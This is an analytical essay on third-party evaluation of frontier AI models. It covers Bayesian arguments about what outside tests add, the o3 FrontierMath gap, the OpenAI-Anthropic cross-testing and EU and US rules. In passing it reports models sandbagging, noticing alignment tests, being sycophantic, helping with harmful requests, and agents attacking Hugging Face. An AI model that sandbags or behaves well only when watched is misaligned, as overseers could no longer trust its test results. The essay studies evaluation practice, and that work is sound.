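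Three additions, short enough to fit in a paragraph, would make the result informative. The most valuable is one typical question with the dangerous details removed. Contamination is a poor reason to withhold it, because a later model that memorised this question would gain at most 3 points, far less than the margin of error, and the evaluator could drop the question from future tests.

A comparison score should come next. A model that gets 20 correct answers adds little if biologists with a search engine average 18, but the result is alarming if they average five. Finally, a government institute that has read all 33 questions should confirm that the published one is typical, that the answer key is sound and that refusals did not lower the score. If Anthropic were willing to publish only one of the three, it should be the question, since a biologist who read it could roughly estimate how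 well colleagues would do.

Cryptographic proof would be quick here but would add little. FlashProve could process 33 replies of 1,024 tokens each in about five minutes. But the public couldn't check the proofs, because doing so requires the questions and replies. Few readers doubt that Anthropic put these questions to Claude.

A low score would require more disclosure because a weak prompt could produce one even if the model had the knowledge. If the model got only two of the 33 questions right, the interval would run from about 2% to 20%, but that range would not account for a weak prompt. Anthropic should then publish its prompts and token limit or, if they are too sensitive, let the institute try its own prompts on the same questions and report whether the score rises.

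## What outside assessment adds to a developer's own tests

If a government institute tried its own prompts on Anthropic's 33 questions and the model still did badly, readers would have more reason to believe that the model lacked the knowledge. How much more depends on how different the institute's attempt was from Anthropic's. An outside result adds information to the extent that it should change the beliefs of someone who has already seen the developer's result. Weeks of careful outside testing can therefore add far less than an afternoon spent examining the right log.

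### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) names three roles for outside assessors: confirmation (checking the developer's own tests), robustness (testing the same claim by another method) and supplementation (supplying missing expertise).

Outside assessors can confirm a developer's findings by re-running a test, reviewing its design or examining the whole argument from scores to decision. METR did the last of these for Anthropic in 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not quite negligible. Anthropic published METR's review of the argument alongside the report.

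OpenAI used a design review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It had trained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could do with it. Few outsiders could repeat training on that scale, so OpenAI shared its methods and test records with outside reviewers for several weeks and asked for recommendations. It changed the training process in response, and published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

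These reviews have different gaps. Someone who reads only documents sees the safeguards as their designers intended them. Someone who reviews only a test's design won't find a bug that appears when the test runs, but re-running the test can catch it. The Forum suggests concentrating re-runs on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. In the example of the 50 servers, a second run is well worth doing if the first score is 40%, because the second might reach the company's limit of 50%, but it would hardly matter if the first score is 4%.

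To add robustness, outside assessors choose their own methods. Examples include METR's time horizons and attempts to break a model's safeguards. The Forum says that agreement between independent parties who used different methods is a reason for greater confidence, but warns that outside methods vary in quality and that few people have both testing skill and subject knowledge.

Outside experts often supplement a developer's tests by taking part in the developer's own assessment. OpenAI asked biology experts to try their own scenarios on a version of its model that refuses nothing, and to rate how much the model would help a novice. Specialists also know which scores to distrust. On two of SecureBio's biology tests, two strong models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, so SecureBio corrects for refusals before it compares models.

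### What a second pass should change

An invented example shows how much these functions can add. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. The developer's test misses the ability in 30% of models that have it and correctly clears 95% of models that don't. The test finds nothing dangerous in the new model.

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the ability, and 60 of those would pass. Of the 800 safe models, 760 would pass. The chance that a model that passed is dangerous is therefore

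$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = \frac{60}{820} \approx 7.3\%$$

Suppose an outsider then runs a second test with the same error rates, and the model passes again. If the two tests' errors are independent, the second test would miss 18 of the 60 dangerous models and clear 722 of the 760 safe ones. The reader's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous should fall to 18/740, or 2.4%.

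But if the outsider used similar tasks and a similar harness, the second test might have an 80% chance of missing what the first one missed. It would then pass 48 of the 60 dangerous models, and the reader's belief that the model is dangerous should fall only to 6.2%. Even with a starting figure other than 20%, a pass on the separate test cuts the odds of danger by about two thirds, compared with about a sixth for a pass on the overlapping test.

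A failed second test would change the reader's estimate much more. The separate test would flag 80 of the 820 models that had passed the first test, and 42 of those 80 would be dangerous, so the estimated chance that a flagged model is dangerous would rise from 7.3% to more than 50%. If the overlapping test flagged a model, the estimate would rise only to 24%. The value of an outside test therefore depends on how likely it was to find something the developer had missed.

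An exact repeat of the developer's test has all the same blind spots, so a reader who trusted the first result keeps an estimate of about 7.3%. The repeat is more useful to a reader who thinks the developer would have announced a pass whatever happened, because that reader's estimate is still 20% after the announcement. An honest outsider's repeat lowers it to 7.3%.

### What unclear reporting costs

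Now suppose the reader no longer knows how good the tests were, because the developer's report leaves the quality of elicitation unclear. The test misses 30% of dangerous models if elicitation was good and 90% if it was poor. If the reader considers both equally likely, the average miss rate is 60%, and a pass on the developer's test lowers the reader's belief that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 13.6%.

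| What the reader has seen | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Developer's pass, elicitation known to be good | 7.3% |
| The same, plus a pass on a separate outside test | 2.4% |
| The same, plus a pass on an overlapping outside test | 6.2% |
| Developer's pass, elicitation unclear | 13.6% |
| The same, plus a separate outside pass that is equally unclear | 9.1% |
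| The same, plus a separate outside pass with good elicitation | 4.7% |

A single passing result that is clearly reported leaves less doubt than two that are not. A developer could therefore help its readers more by properly describing how it elicited the model's capabilities than by commissioning a second report as vague as its own.

The table also helps to compare the Forum's three functions. An outsider who reads the developer's logs and confirms that the elicitation was good lowers the reader's belief that the model is dangerous from 13.6% to 7.3%, without running any tests. If the logs show that the elicitation was poor, the figure rises to 19.1%, close to the 20% held before any test. A pass on a separate test lowers belief from 7.3% to 2.4%. Expertise can lower it about as far. If specialists helped the developer build one test that missed only 10% of dangerous models, a single pass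 would lower belief from 20% to 2.6%.

All these error rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for most tests of dangerous abilities. Real abilities also come in degrees. The calculation is better for comparing kinds of evidence than for estimating the risk of a particular model.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, many of which take a specialist hours or days. When the research institute Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, the available models solved about 2% of them. A month later OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2%, as Pillay (2024) reported in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to customers and found that it scored about 10%.

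Chance can't explain the 15-point gap, which has a margin of error of about 7 points if OpenAI used the 180 problems that existed in late 2024 and Epoch used its later set of 290. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computing power on each problem or an easier selection of problems. Epoch had no part in OpenAI's test, so it could only guess. The two also tested different versions of the model. OpenAI had tested a pre-release version in December, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, and Dataconomy (2025) describes the public version as tuned for use in products.

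The choice of problems can't account for the whole gap if the newer set contains the older one. The released model solved about 29 of the 290 problems in the newer set. Even if all 29 were among the 180 in the older set, and the model could also have solved the ten problems that Epoch had since made public, it would have scored about 22% on the older set.

The harness and computing power probably mattered a lot. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that OpenAI reported a score of over 32% for a smaller model, o3-mini, when it could run Python code, while Epoch got 11%. Epoch also raised its token limit tenfold to 1 million in November 2025 because models kept reaching it. Its April test of o3 therefore probably allowed only 100,000 tokens, and the 10% score should count as a lower bound for that setup.

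OpenAI had partly disclosed the difference. Its research chief, Mark Chen, had said that the score of over 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and the results OpenAI published in December included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. Epoch's test is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI misreported its score. It mainly showed which of the two December figures a customer should expect. Anyone who had planned to use o3 for mathematics because of the higher score should have cut their expectations by more than half, but the test showed much less about what OpenAI could achieve with a large budget.

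### What Epoch's retest could not find

Epoch and OpenAI used overlapping sets of problems, so they shared any mistakes in them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. If models had no chance of a correct mark on a third of the old problems, a score of 10% would mean that o3 had solved about 15% of the rest. Repeating the original test, however independently, would not have revealed these errors unless someone had also checked the answers.

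OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems, owned them, and could see the solutions to all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Most readers didn't know this at first. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the terms. Before Epoch ran its own test, its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that he believed OpenAI's score was accurate but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the 50 problems whose solutions were held back, The Decoder reported.

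This history is a reason to discount Epoch's favorable results about OpenAI. It is hardly a reason to discount the 10%, which is unflattering to OpenAI and therefore more believable if Epoch felt any pressure to please the company.

A retest that agrees with the developer is also informative. Epoch AI compared its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, with published scores for eight leading models. Seven of those scores came from the models' developers, and the eighth, for a Mistral model, came from another outside tester. The developers' scores averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, well within the margin of error. Epoch's margins for individual models were wide enough to hide an exaggeration of 3 or 4 points, but nothing suggested exaggeration on the scale of the o3 gap.

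The two cases probably differ because they involve different kinds of test. A better harness can do little to improve answers to multiple-choice questions. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports that changing the harness moved the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Outside results can therefore surprise readers most on tests like these, where differences between scores are also hardest to explain. Outside evaluators can also run into technical problems. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, connection errors affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally counted those as wrong under its scoring rule.

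### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal tests of misaligned behaviour on the other's public models. Both companies switched off some of their outer safety filters for the tests and published their findings in August. These tests came closer to the "truly separate" case than Epoch's did, because two teams had developed them for different models without coordinating.

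In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had a Claude model hold more than 1,000 long conversations with each model in invented situations. Another copy of Claude scored the transcripts, nearly always without being told which model it was judging. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with clearly harmful requests, such as how to make improvised bombs, more readily than the team expected when their standing instructions encouraged this. A direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, and some came to endorse a simulated user's apparent delusions.

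The public learned more from the outside assessment than OpenAI did, because it had much less information to begin with. OpenAI (2025) wrote that most of the weaknesses matched problems it was already working on, and that the strong results for its reasoning models confirmed its own findings. It saw more novelty in the unusual scenarios, such as those in which a model might report its operator's wrongdoing to outsiders. But by the time the findings came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and was already replacing the assessed models.

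Both companies also published results that favoured their rival. Anthropic rated o3 as at least as well aligned as its own models overall. OpenAI tested 60 forbidden requests with about 20 kinds of jailbreak each, and its automated grader gave Claude slightly lower marks than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the errors and concluded that the grader had caused most of the difference. It graded blunt refusals well but often misjudged replies that steered the user towards something harmless. In one case, a landlord asked how to turn away disabled tenants without saying so. Claude Opus 4 answered with lawful screening criteria and a reminder of the fair housing rules, but the grader counted this as a successful jailbreak.

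Anthropic had a similar problem when it ran OpenAI's models in a text-only harness that it had built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with their tools in about 6% of transcripts. Bowman and colleagues thought these errors made the most complex scenarios hard to interpret but didn't much affect the findings on misuse and sycophancy. That seems right, since a model can be sycophantic without using tools.

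Both problems arise because the outsider works separately from the developer, which is also what made the exchange valuable. A test that an outsider designed for other models is less likely to share the developer's blind spots, but the outsider is also more likely to misuse the model or misread its replies. The developer can address both problems by helping with the setup, while the outsider chooses the tasks and reads the transcripts.

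A test can also favour a model it wasn't designed for. OpenAI's staff had written some of their prompts by looking for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, then gave the same prompts to Claude. The Claude models did better than o3, but OpenAI had expected this because the prompts targeted its own models. Claude might have had different weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

Bowman and colleagues expect such exchanges to remain a small part of their safety testing because organising them takes so much work. They see more promise in publishing test materials for anyone to use. Published materials would reach more evaluators, but developers' and outsiders' results would overlap more if they all used the same ones.

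### Good behaviour that the model may have staged

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task in Apollo Research's sandbagging test. But in 52% of the samples where it had a motive to do badly, its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test.

The other 48% of samples, in which the model showed no visible suspicion, also offer some reassurance. If the figures of 99.6% and 52% cover the same samples, at most 0.4% of all answers were wrong. Even if all the wrong answers fell within that 48%, the model was still right in at least 99.2% of that group. A model that cheated whenever it failed to notice a test would have done much worse.

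GPT-5.5 may still have recognised the test without saying so in its reasoning. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model would sandbag if it thought the stakes were real, and that honest models pass 95% of the time. If a sandbagging model has only a 10% chance of passing, a pass lowers the reader's estimate to 2.6%. If such a model always recognises the test and therefore always passes, a pass leaves the estimate almost unchanged. A reader who considers both cases equally likely should end up at 12.6%. Signs that the model suspected a test therefore weaken the evidence much as an unclear report would, although here the evaluator did nothing wrong.

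Apollo Research's earlier work, *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, describes GPT-5 sandbagging to avoid losing abilities. Apollo's methods can evidently catch this behaviour in at least some models, so the good result is much stronger evidence than a pass on a test that no model had ever failed.

More realistic tests help only partly. UK AISI improved its harness until models could no longer reliably tell its simulated work from real use. But when asked, the models could still distinguish alignment tests from ordinary tasks, because the tasks revealed their purpose. Forkast reports that a version of GPT-5.5 said it suspected a test in 43% of samples, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this drop doesn't prove that Sol was easier to test.

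In *Scheming research*, Apollo Research drew a suitably narrow conclusion about Sol. It found no evidence that Sol poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. Readers who were worried about those models have reason to be about as worried about Sol. Apollo Research (2026) points out that the European Union's Code of Practice requires developers to build safety margins into their decisions where such doubts remain.

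If Apollo had not read the model's reasoning, the public would have seen a nearly perfect score and had little reason to question it. OpenAI deserves some credit for giving Apollo access to the reasoning and then publicising the finding that made its own score less convincing.

### When outside work adds little

An outside report adds little if the evaluator ran the developer's test in the developer's setup. SecureBio found a gap between o1 and o3 because it ran its own, harder virology test rather than the test OpenAI had used.

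Time matters too, because evaluators with only a few days rarely build their own harness. If haste raised the separate test's miss rate from 30% to 60%, a second pass would lower the reader's belief from 7.3% to 4.7% instead of 2.4%.

Restrictions on publishing similarly make a pass less informative. Suppose that half of all bad results are published as passes, because the evaluator softens them or the developer has the worst parts removed. A second passing result then lowers belief that there is a problem only to 5%. Published bad results remain as informative as before, because nobody had a motive to invent them.

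A developer might instead block a bad report. If readers know that the test took place and that a good result would have appeared, silence should raise their belief as much as a published failure would, from 7.3% to more than 50%. If they think there is an even chance that nobody ran a test, silence should raise it only to about 11%. Evaluators can therefore make suppression harder by announcing a test before they know the result. Under contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025, outside testers needed written approval to publish, and their findings about an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information.

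Payment from the developer seems to matter less than the evaluator's right to publish. xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4 and gave it free computing power, but Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept full control over what it published. Epoch reported that Grok 4 solved one of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, or 2%.

These weaknesses often occur together. Suppose an evaluator spends a few days running the developer's test in the developer's harness, has a 90% chance of missing whatever the developer missed, and half of its bad results are changed to passes. If its report says the model passed, a reader who thought there was a 7.3% chance that the model had a problem should lower that estimate to 7.1%.

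## What moves developers to meet these standards

Readers learn almost nothing from a rushed outside test run in the developer's own harness, but the developer can still truthfully say that an outside organisation tested its model. A better test takes more staff time, may delay the release and may reveal a problem. Unless somebody rewards the better test or penalises the worse one, the developer has good commercial reasons to choose the worse one.

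Unclear numbers also help developers at a launch. Most readers compare a headline score with the last one they saw, and few look up the tools or the number of runs behind it. A company that publishes only its score in a shared harness could look far behind a rival that publishes its score in the best harness it could build. Some vagueness is innocent. If a fault spoils three of ten planned runs in launch week, tired staff will probably average the other seven instead of starting again.

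Developers also choose their evaluators, which can distort results even if everyone is honest. A company that has promised stronger protections if its model reaches a certain score would rather invite back the team whose harness got lower scores from its model.

Companies have reasons to find out whether their models are dangerous. A model that helps someone attack a hospital would also hurt its developer, and many employees want to know about dangers before a release. But these are much stronger reasons to find out privately than to publish results that outsiders can check.

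### Grading the developers

Anyone can grade a company's published documents without its permission. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to grade 12 companies' safety frameworks, which describe how a company will look for and respond to severe risks. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Scores were even lower for outside replication of tests for dangerous abilities.

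| Mark for outside replication | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic |
| 25% | Amazon, OpenAI |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI |
| 0% | Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia |

Even these marks are generous, because a company can meet the criterion without any replication by having an outsider run the test in the first place. Nobody then checks the outsider's work. All 12 companies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently.

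The grades measure written promises, and conduct can be better or worse. By October 2026, Anthropic had agreed that it could not veto METR's findings, which is more than the framework graded in the study promised. A company can also raise its grade just by promising more. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. The study discloses that SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped G42 write its framework. G42 came third overall but got no marks for replication.

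Grades are supposed to influence developers through reputation, since companies want to attract good recruits and stay on good terms with regulators. The evidence for this is thin. Of the four works Stelling and colleagues cite in support, one is a study of contraceptive use among Nigerian schoolchildren, evidently cited by mistake. The other three are about recruitment or the shaming of corporate offenders in general.

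Public ratings did not stop xAI from weakening its commitment to outside testing. Its February 2025 framework committed it to having outside teams test its safeguards, but the August 2025 version said only that xAI "may" give vetted outside teams unredacted copies of its publications. SaferAI had been publishing ratings of AI companies since October 2024.

A grade based on what companies actually did would be harder to game. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) moves toward such a grade by comparing the outside testing of eight companies' models with the terms of the European Union's Code of Practice.

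### Evaluators who hold out for better terms

An evaluator can refuse to work on bad terms, or it can accept them and state publicly what it was denied. SecureBio took the second option when it disclosed, under AEF-1, that it had been given four days with Astra.

Refusing to do rushed tests works only if almost every evaluator joins in. If five organisations could do a biology test and each has an 80% chance of holding out for 20 days, the chance that all five do so is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In the other two-thirds of cases, the developer finds someone willing to do the test in less time. Even if each organisation has a 95% chance of holding out, the developer succeeds 23% of the time. A successful boycott also leaves the public with no outside test at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks the companies hold all the bargaining power, told NPR that changing this would take laws that mandate outside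 evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

Disclosure doesn't depend on what other evaluators do, and it lets readers compare how developers treat evaluators. It may have helped SecureBio get much more time with a later version of Astra. But OpenAI was also under pressure by then because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the extra time can't be attributed to disclosure alone.

### Crash ratings for cars

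Euro NCAP has published independent crash ratings for new cars since 1997, using the same tests for every manufacturer. Carmakers attacked the programme at first and said the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Manufacturers now take part voluntarily because good ratings increase sales.

This kind of competition can spread through a process economists call unravelling. In a simple example, three AI companies would score 80, 60 and 40 on a common test, but none has published a result, so buyers assume the average of 60 for each. The company with 80 gains by publishing. Buyers then assume that the other two average 50, which gives the company with 60 a reason to publish as well. After it does, only the company with 40 has not published, and buyers know this is because its score is the lowest.

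The process fails if buyers don't notice that a company hasn't published its score. If the two weaker companies advertise scores of 85 and 82 from tests they designed themselves, the first company's honest 80 looks the worst of the three. A shared test therefore needs a name that buyers recognise and ask for. Its scores also have to stay comparable. Euro NCAP has changed its tests many times, but it marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. Developers did not do this when they changed how they ran SWE-bench Verified.

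Car safety has another advantage that is harder to copy, which is that people ride in the cars they buy. A bank that buys an AI model cares whether it makes mistakes with loans, but the bank is unlikely to be the main victim if the model helps a stranger make a weapon. Competition for trust should therefore improve evidence about everyday reliability sooner than evidence about catastrophic risks.

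### Conditions in purchasing contracts

Large buyers could write these standards into their contracts. For example, a government department could refuse to sign until it had an outside evaluation that stated the harness, the token limit, the number of runs and the number of refusals. Many large buyers already test models themselves, so they have staff who could read such a report.

A purchasing contract would have to require the developer to publish the evaluation report, because otherwise the developer could show it to the buyer in confidence and nobody else would benefit. The buyer would also have to be prepared to go without the model if the developer refuses. That is hard when rivals are already using it, and a government that wants the newest model for its own agencies may be no more willing to wait than a bank. Purchasing rules are promising, but so far it is hard to find a system card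 that became clearer because a customer insisted.

Insurers could apply similar pressure by charging less to developers that undergo credible outside assessment, as Tech Policy Press suggests. But insurers price risks from past losses, and there is no record of losses from a global AI disaster. The proposal also depends on clear liability laws, since a company has little reason to insure against harm it won't have to pay for.

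### A common fund

The same article describes a common fund that could pay for evaluations. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million as of July 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

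Even $10 million a year would pay for up to ten audits at AAL-2, the second of Brundage and colleagues' four levels, which they estimate would cost $1 million or more each. The experiment in Gujarat also gives some reason to expect more truthful reports when companies neither choose nor pay their auditors.

But nobody has set up this fund, and its income would be voluntary. Companies could save money by never joining, or stop contributing if they disliked their assessors. The article proposes that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum convene the founders and provide the initial funding. That might get the fund started quickly, but the nonprofit would need firm control over appointments from the start. Rotation would face the same shortage of specialists as random assignment, and developers would still control access.

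### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and companies can show that they comply with it by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to the European Commission, the Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

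Under Appendix 3.5 of the chapter *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories "will ensure" that qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model, with two exceptions. NPR understates this commitment by describing outside evaluation as something the Act recommends.

The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, and there must be no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks or create materially different risks. A new flagship could rarely meet these conditions, though a cheaper version of an old model might.

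The second exception applies if the company can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could weaken a boycott, because if every evaluator refused a four-day job, the developer might say that it couldn't find one. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, would have grounds to reject that excuse, because the company has to justify its use of the exception and the Code entitles evaluators to adequate time, with at least 20 business days as the usual example.

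Evaluators count as independent only if they do not depend on the company financially, operationally or managerially, and reach their conclusions free from its control. OpenAI's legal right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol fits that definition poorly, even though METR reported no misuse of that right.

Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to be reproducible, and the glossary defines reproducibility much as the National Academies do. But companies can demonstrate it in several ways. They can have outsiders reproduce the result, or securely release the data, code and methods to the AI Office. They can also point to their use of public interfaces and standard tools, which is far weaker evidence because it doesn't require anyone to have repeated the evaluation.

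### A duty to be tested and a duty to explain the test

The Code covers both outside testing and the reporting of methods, but most of the explanation goes to the AI Office. If a law required only outside testing, a tester could have reported the first score in the 50-server example, 20%, without mentioning the 100-command limit. Companies that only had to report their methods could describe very clearly tests that no outsider had checked.

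| Information | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | All that are relevant to the risks | A high-level description, if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks |
| How the company ran and scored each test and elicited the model | A description | Nothing specified |
| Examples of the model's inputs and outputs | At least five random samples per test, and more on request | Nothing specified |
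| Outside evaluators' reports | Any available, subject to confidentiality | Whatever the evaluator can and does publish |
| Redactions | Only those that national security law requires | Those that protect safeguards or commercial secrets |

Even five random samples are likely to reveal a common fault. If 20 of the 50 attempts in the example had stopped at the command limit, five random transcripts would have about a 93% chance of including at least one of them. An alert official would probably see the problem and ask for more. If a rarer fault affected one attempt in ten on a large test, five samples would miss it 59% of the time, while 30 would miss it only 4%.

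However, the official may see the samples late. Companies must normally send the AI Office the full report by the day of release, but the office may let them send an interim version by then and the rest up to 15 business days later. The interim version must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, but need not include the test methods.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates them to 29 August. One set of questions covered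 independent outside evaluations. The Commission has not named the companies that received it.

The office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the experts who led the chapter's drafting had called for 100 staff in the AI Safety unit, in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

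### American law

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they manage risks from models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is only about the price of one AAL-2 audit. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Because the fine depends on what the company has promised, the law also gives companies a reason to promise little. For example, a company that says it "may" consult outside evaluators would hardly violate its framework by not consulting them.

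NPR reported at the end of September 2026 that no law, including New York's RAISE Act, required third-party evaluation, and that the federal FRONTIER Act bill had not changed this. That left the voluntary pledge that six companies had just signed at the White House. The nonprofit Fathom has been pushing for laws that would set up "independent verification organizations" to examine AI companies' work.

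### The case against fixed rules

Rules like these can make evaluations worse. A company that knows what a template requires can satisfy it with little effort, for instance by choosing its most harmless test question as the published example. Volkswagen's engineers could design around the laboratory emissions test because it was fixed. The Code's random samples are a good defence because a company can't polish the transcripts without knowing which ones it will have to send.

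Companies can also influence the criteria used to evaluate them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* announces that the company helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for third parties to check. Developers know their systems best, so criteria written without them might be unworkable. But they also have an interest in criteria that their models already meet.

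Another worry is that compliance will take time away from research, because the people who would fill in the forms are often the people who invent new tests. An evaluator with ten researchers would lose the equivalent of two if each spent one day a week on paperwork. SecureBio built a harder virology test, and METR published three estimates for Sol, without a template requiring it. Rules can also go out of date. A law that had made every developer report SWE-bench Verified would now require a score that OpenAI no longer considers meaningful. And rules may favour whatever an inspector can easily check. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science left the interpretation of results out of its guidance, although readers need help with that at least as much as with logs and version numbers.

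Finally, there may not be enough evaluators. The Code's drafters assumed that the safety chapter would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. If each released two major models a year, and each model needed a 20-day evaluation in each of the Code's four named areas of risk, there would be 40 to 120 evaluations a year. One team working 220 days a year could do 11 of them, so 4 to 11 teams could do them all if releases were evenly spaced and any team could do any evaluation. Neither is true, so more teams would be needed, but finding them might still be possible. The drafters also warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. With 200 models a year, the same calculation gives 73 teams, and the world has only a few dozen evaluation organisations. A broad mandate would then bring in inexperienced firms or make the second exception routine.

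These objections are strongest against laws that prescribe particular tests or require an outside evaluation of every model. They are much weaker against a requirement to report the token limit, the number of runs and the number of refusals, because evaluators already have those figures and can publish them in minutes.

### What has changed so far

Public embarrassment seems to have changed developers' behavior more than any of these levers has. Altman promised employee-like access after the attack on Hugging Face, and within about two months both OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let some evaluators publish conclusions without the company's approval. The timing doesn't prove that embarrassment caused these changes, but the earlier terms had been much more restrictive. Evaluators have also influenced developers by disclosing their working conditions.

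Legal requirements have led to some new documents, including OpenAI's public Frontier Governance Framework, which is written around specific regulatory obligations such as risk assessment and model reporting. The framework is useful for understanding how the company manages risk, but readers still need the details of a particular test to understand its score. Grading has not clearly led developers to improve. Stelling and colleagues found that both frameworks revised during their study, xAI's and Google DeepMind's, had become vaguer in places. The EU Code may have improved reporting the most, since signatories must give the AI Office details that system cards often leave out, but outsiders can't tell because those reports are not public.
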